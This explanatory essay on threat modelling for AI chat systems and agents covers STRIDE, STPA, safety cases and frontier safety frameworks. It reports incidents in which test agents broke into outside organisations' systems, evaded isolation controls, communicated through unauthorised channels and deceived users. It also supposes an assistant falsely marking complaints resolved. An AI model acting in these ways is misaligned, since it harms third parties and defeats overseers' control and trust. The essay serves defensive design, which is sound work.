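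| Behaviour lies in trained weights, not in the architecture drawn | Diagrams never showed the code inside a process | Nobody can read the weights the way an engineer reads code |
| An update can change behaviour while the diagram stays the same | So can an update to a software library | The change can affect any topic, and the supplier can't list everything that changed |

Software has long had to handle unlimited input. A login page, for example, accepts any string as a password, but its code only has to handle a match or a mismatch. The cases a chat system must handle can't be reduced to a short list, and two messages that differ by one word may need opposite answers. Microsoft adds that models perform unevenly across languages, dialects and cultures, so a team that tests only in standard English may miss failures that other customers encounter every day.

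Variation in the output matters less than people tend to assume. A team can often reduce it by having the software always pick the most probable token, and can measure what remains by repeating its tests. Reducing variation does not correct errors, however, so an assistant with the wrong returns deadline would give that deadline more consistently.

The claim about weights is the most serious. A data flow diagram also leaves out an ordinary program's code, but someone can open that code and find the line that produced a wrong result. A language model has no such line. Spam filters that learn from examples had the same problem long before chat systems, but they have only two possible outputs. Unreadable weights also make updates harder to handle, because the shop has to find out what has changed by testing.

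So a list of specific failures will always be incomplete. Lists for older systems were incomplete too. The students, for example, found about a third of the threats to a publishing system. With conversational AI, however, a team can't fill the gaps by reading the component more carefully.

### Listing genres and limiting consequences

Shostack compares new security problems in language models to new songs on Spotify. Songs appear constantly, but a listener can make sense of an unfamiliar one by its genre, and Shostack intends PHANTOM-B's eight headings to work the same way. Under "hallucination", it would have been enough for the owner of the British shop to ask what happens if the chatbot makes up an offer, without foreseeing a code for 80 per cent off.

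This works as long as the next problem resembles an earlier one. STRIDE was more than twenty years old when people began to talk about prompt injection, and none of its categories would readily have suggested it. A broad category also helps little with testing, because a team that has listed "hallucination" still has to decide which false statements would matter.

Another reply is that a team can limit what the system can do without predicting what it will write. Microsoft concedes that "we cannot anticipate every misuse or emergent behavior", but still treats threat modelling as a way to make failures less likely and less harmful. It advises teams to set "never do" boundaries around actions the system must not take whatever the benefit, and to limit the "blast radius", how far the damage from a failure can spread.

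Traditional threat modelling has long let teams accept a risk they understand, so it is unfair of Microsoft to also claim that the method assumes risks can be "100% mitigated". Microsoft's argument about scale is better. A failure that occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global product, so the team needs a plan for it. The shop, with 10,000 messages a month, would see the same failure about once in eight years.

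Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, show what such limits might look like for an agent that resolves calendar clashes. The agent has tools to list events, change events and send email. In their example, a user's appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and discloses the appointment in an email to her colleagues, even though nobody has attacked the system and each tool has worked as intended.

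A second model could check outgoing emails for sensitive details, but it might not recognise one. Doshi and colleagues instead write two rules that ordinary software can enforce:

- An email must not contain event details that are private to people other than its recipient.
- After every change to an event, the agent must send one email to each person attending.

Software outside the model would check each tool call before it runs. Depending on the rule, it would block the call, require it, allow it, or ask the user to confirm. To support these checks, Doshi and colleagues want every tool to have labels for what it can do, whether its data is confidential and whether its output is trustworthy.

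They tested the idea in Alloy, a program that searches a simplified description of a system for any sequence of steps, up to a set length, that breaks a rule. Alloy quickly found leaks without the rules in place but found none once they were added, and the agent could still move a meeting and notify everyone.

This guarantee is stronger than a filter can give, but it holds only for the simplified description. Doshi and colleagues have yet to build the software that would enforce the rules on a real agent. The guarantee also depends on correct labels, and the rules can be stricter than they look because anything derived from private information counts as private. Read literally, that includes the meeting's new time, which the agent chose to fit round the appointment, so somebody would have to approve sending it. Doshi and colleagues cover only agents with one narrow task, since they think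 it is hard to write precise requirements for a general-purpose agent.

### When the words do the harm

Limits on tools help much less in a plain chat. Suppose a general-purpose assistant has no tools, no memory and no private data. A user asks whether she can safely mix two cleaning products, and the assistant wrongly says yes. The team could not have prevented this by withholding a permission, because the assistant didn't need one to answer. The harm depends on what she does next, which the team can't control.

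The calendar rule works because software can compare a label on the data with the recipient of an email. Software has no comparable label for whether a reply is true or suits the person reading it. Harm that builds up over a long conversation is even harder to check for, because each reply may be acceptable on its own.

An operator could restrict the assistant to approved answers, but customers would then have a menu instead of a chat. The operator could keep the chat by using approved text only for the most dangerous topics, such as the shop's policy paragraph for refunds, but software would sometimes fail to recognise messages about those topics.

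The objection largely holds here. A team can estimate how often the assistant gives bad advice about cleaning products, but it can't rule out dangerous answers on subjects it never tested. Microsoft advises rethinking features that nobody can defend without unacceptable harm. For an assistant that only talks, this may mean refusing some subjects or keeping the product from some users, and accepting that both limits will sometimes fail.

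### The model as a source of unauthorised action

In most of the threats described so far, a person attacks the system or the system makes a mistake. But in July 2026, two developers disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into computers at outside organisations, which nobody had told them to attack.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of them, models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems. The tests measured how well models can attack computers, so the models were instructed to break into a fictional target. They were also told that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that ran the test environment.

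The three models behaved differently when signs appeared that their targets were real. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 eventually identified the system as real in its written reasoning and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation and published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model stopped once it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing much from this comparison because it comes from three separate incidents, not an experiment.

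The models at OpenAI had no open path to the internet, but they found ways round the controls meant to isolate them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they communicated through unauthorised channels and then entered Hugging Face's systems, which it describes as "dangerous actions that no human directed". Many of the agents were stuck on very hard exercises and looked for answers elsewhere. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises in the test, and 93 per cent of the exercises the agents discussed with one another came from those 198.

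Anthropic considers its incident closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. OpenAI blames its own incident on both misaligned behaviour and weak safeguards, and thinks training that rewarded complex forms of cheating may have contributed. A threat model should allow for both operational failures and misalignment, because a team can fix an open connection in an afternoon but can't retrain a supplier's model.

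Milder cases are more common. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by an organisation that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and did something deceptive. None of the agents managed to disable monitoring or erase the logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught every case.

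The catalogue can't show how often this happens, because METR picked the most interesting cases from its own tests and took most of the others from public documents. It also can't rule out worse incidents that companies missed or didn't report. Routine monitoring helps only if people use it and act on what they see. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time it published its account had noticed nothing. One OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet in late May, but the alert that led staff to the intrusion didn't come until 19 July.

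Such a model is hard to fit into the usual categories. An outside attacker has his own aims and needs a way in, whereas these models were already running inside the developer's systems, and Anthropic found no sign that its models pursued any goal beyond the test. An ordinary bug doesn't try another route when the first one fails. An employee who breaks the rules to meet a target is perhaps closer, but that comparison can lead to the mistake Shostack calls anthropomorphization. A team can't rely on fear of dismissal to restrain a model, as a manager can with an employee.

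### Where the model belongs on the diagram

The team can still draw the model as a process with its own boundary, for the same reasons as with the healthcare assistant. It should also name the model as a possible source of threats. AWS's form for threat statements begins with a source, so a team could write, "An agent that can't complete its task uses a service it can access for a purpose the service was not meant to serve."

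The team should therefore treat a missing arrow on the diagram as an assumption, write it down, and test it by trying to connect from inside the system. A diagram of Anthropic's tests based on the written plan would have had no arrow to the internet, and the STRIDE questions would not have revealed one. Anthropic lists a check of all internet access paths among the measures that could have prevented its incidents. In OpenAI's case, the diagram would have included the important arrow, because the agents had permission to use an internal service for installing software. For that arrow, the team should ask what else a capable agent could do with the service.

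Microsoft's advice to start with assets could also mislead a team here. A test environment full of fictional data contains little worth protecting, so a team that ranked systems by their contents would put it near the bottom. Anthropic now treats capable agents as a substantial threat in themselves, even when they have no access to anything sensitive. The team therefore has to consider what the agent can reach outside the system, including computers owned by people with no connection to the system.

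A support chatbot has much less scope for this kind of behaviour than the models in both developers' tests, which ran with reduced safeguards on tasks that called for attacking computers. Anthropic believes that the safeguards on its released products would have blocked what its models did. The shop is likely to face a more ordinary version of this threat. If the system prompt tells an assistant to resolve every complaint, and a tool lets it edit complaint records, it might mark complaints as resolved when they aren't. The defence is to give the assistant no tool that can alter the data used to measure its success.

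### Starting from unsafe actions

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method from safety engineering, used in aviation among other fields, that doesn't begin with attackers or broken parts. A team applies it in five steps:

1. Name the losses that it wants to prevent, such as a customer's death or a leaked address.
2. Describe the hazards, meaning states of the system that could lead to those losses.
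3. Draw who or what controls each part of the system, by what actions, and what feedback comes back.
4. Look for ways in which each of those actions could be unsafe.
5. Trace how each unsafe action could come about, and write a constraint to prevent it.

A system can be dangerous even when every component works properly. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the same point about AI, which can lead to a hazard even when it operates exactly as its developers trained it.

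For the fourth step, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a checklist of six ways an action can be unsafe. The examples below apply it to the action of connecting a customer to an employee at the shop.

| The action is | Example at the shop |
|---|---|
| Absent | The customer asks for a person three times, and the assistant keeps apologising |
| Incorrect | A customer in danger reaches someone trained only in refunds |
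| Mistimed | The employee joins after the customer has left |
| Out of sequence | The assistant closes the chat before handing it over |
| Prolonged | The employee stays in a finished chat while others wait |
| Stopped early | The chat ends when the employee's shift does |

The third row covers the customer who gives up. The shop's data flow diagram already had an arrow from the chats to the employees, but the STRIDE questions for that arrow are about tampering, leaks and loss of service. Few people answering them would think of a slow reply.

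Doshi and colleagues used an adapted form of STPA to find the calendar leak. They listed everyone with a stake in the agent, including people who never use it but attend the meetings it moves. They wrote down what each person values, turned each value into a possible loss, and looked for behaviour that could cause it. Users value privacy, so the analysts could identify an email that reveals a private appointment without having to imagine an attacker.

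STPA also partly answers the open-endedness objection, because a system has far fewer actions than possible inputs. Applying the six-item checklist to the calendar agent's three tools gives 18 questions, whatever its users type. In a plain chat, though, the main action is the reply. "Incorrect" then covers every bad answer the model could give, and the team still can't list those in advance.

Model updates are easier to include. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* treats a data scientist's change to a language model as an action to run through the checklist, so a team would ask what happens if an update comes too early or not at all. *Who Analyses the Analyser* (2026) applies STPA to tools that use a language model for safety analysis. The hazards it finds include unlogged model calls and two outputs silently attributed to different model versions.

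*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent application. It analyses a coding agent inside an imaginary AI company, using what real developers have published about their controls. The agent appears twice in the control structure because it changes the company's code and is also controlled by engineers and safety staff. One unsafe action is that safety staff stop the agent too late. This could happen because the approval procedure is slow, or because someone delays or loses a warning before it reaches the person who can act.

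The paper appeared in June 2026. According to OpenAI, its staff had already seen the agents' messages by then, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the messages were. This closely matches the lost-warning scenario. The match is weak evidence that STPA predicts incidents, because the scenario is general enough to fit many accidents in other industries.

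Carlucci and colleagues also used a related method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), to look for harm that arises from normal variation in everyday work. They identified a "model swap discontinuity", in which a new model arrives overnight while the monitoring is still tuned to the old one. They also identified slow drift, in which staff grant exceptions, remove alerts that never seem to detect anything, and review more code with the same number of people. Each decision is reasonable, but together they weaken several safeguards at once. A support team could drift in the same way if it edits its system prompt, loosens a filter after complaints and cuts its weekly sample of chats.

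Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts would draw different structures and find different hazards. They don't rank the hazards they found, because they had no data on how often anything happens. FRAM assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the controls, so it is a poor fit for agents that look for ways round them. For a small team, STPA is probably most useful for the few actions with serious consequences, such as handovers, refunds and shutdowns.

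### Arguing that a system is safe

A threat model records what could go wrong, so a short one may mean either that the system is safe or that the team didn't look very hard. A safety case, by contrast, is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is "safe for a given application in a given operating environment", according to an established definition quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026). Makers of cars and medical systems use safety cases, as do people responsible for high-rise buildings.

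Part of a safety case for the shop's assistant might look like this.

| Claim | Argument and evidence | After a model update |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic refund exceeds $50 | The refund code checks the order record; tests send amounts straight to the code | Still holds, because the model has no part in the check |
| Customers in danger see the crisis line | A second model detects signs of danger; a counsellor's 60 test conversations | Needs new tests if the update affects the second model |
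| Nothing the assistant writes will seriously harm a customer | No adequate evidence | Still has none |

The last row is useful because it makes the gap visible. Nobody would notice if a threat model lacked an entry about cleaning products. In a safety case, the team has to support the claim or replace it with a narrower one, such as a limit on how often the assistant gives dangerous advice on the subjects the team has tested.

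The last column partly addresses the concern about updates, because the team can see which claims depend on the model's behaviour and test those again. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) proposes reusable templates for this, including patterns for systems whose models change and for tests with no agreed right answer.

A demand for evidence might have helped in Anthropic's tests. The instructions to the model repeated the claim that the test environment had no internet access, but this wasn't evidence for it. A reviewer who asked for evidence would probably have wanted to see someone try to connect.

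A safety case is only as good as the search for problems it relies on. Its writers usually want the product to go ahead, so they may choose evidence that suits the conclusion. They also need a list of threats before they can claim that the team has dealt with every serious one. It therefore makes sense to do the threat model first and write safety cases only for the most important claims.

### The other meaning of "threat model"

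The companies that build the most capable models also use the term "threat model" in their safety frameworks, which are their published policies for managing severe risks. There it usually means a path from something a model can do to harm on a very large scale. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) found such threat models in the first three frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These threat models covered help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that replicate on their own, and the automation of AI research. A later version compares the policies of twelve developers.

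OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), covers a capability only if OpenAI can identify "a causal pathway for a severe harm". For cyberattacks, the path might start with a model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software. A criminal without that skill could get the model to find a flaw, then use it to shut down a hospital network. The developer then has to decide how capable a model must be before that path becomes realistic, and what safeguards it will need at that point.

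| | A product team's threat model | A developer's framework |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One system, with its data and tools | A capability that many products may share |
| Harm | Anything from a wrong refund to a death | Severe harm to the public |
| Main result | Changes to the design | A threshold that triggers tests and safeguards |

The *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls capabilities an indirect proxy for risk. Developers use them partly because they can test a capability without listing everything people might do with it. But they still have to judge how that capability could lead to harm. At OpenAI, an internal group approves the threat models, and the 2025 evaluation gave the company only 25 per cent for outside validation.

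These supplier frameworks cover harms on a far larger scale than a hostile customer review that wins a refund. If a supplier's framework mentions that it maintains threat models, a shop should therefore not conclude that anyone has analysed a support chatbot.

The July incidents involved both meanings. Anthropic and OpenAI were testing for dangerous capabilities to decide what safeguards their models needed, as their frameworks require. The weaknesses were in the test environments, which had processes, data flows and trust boundaries like any other system.
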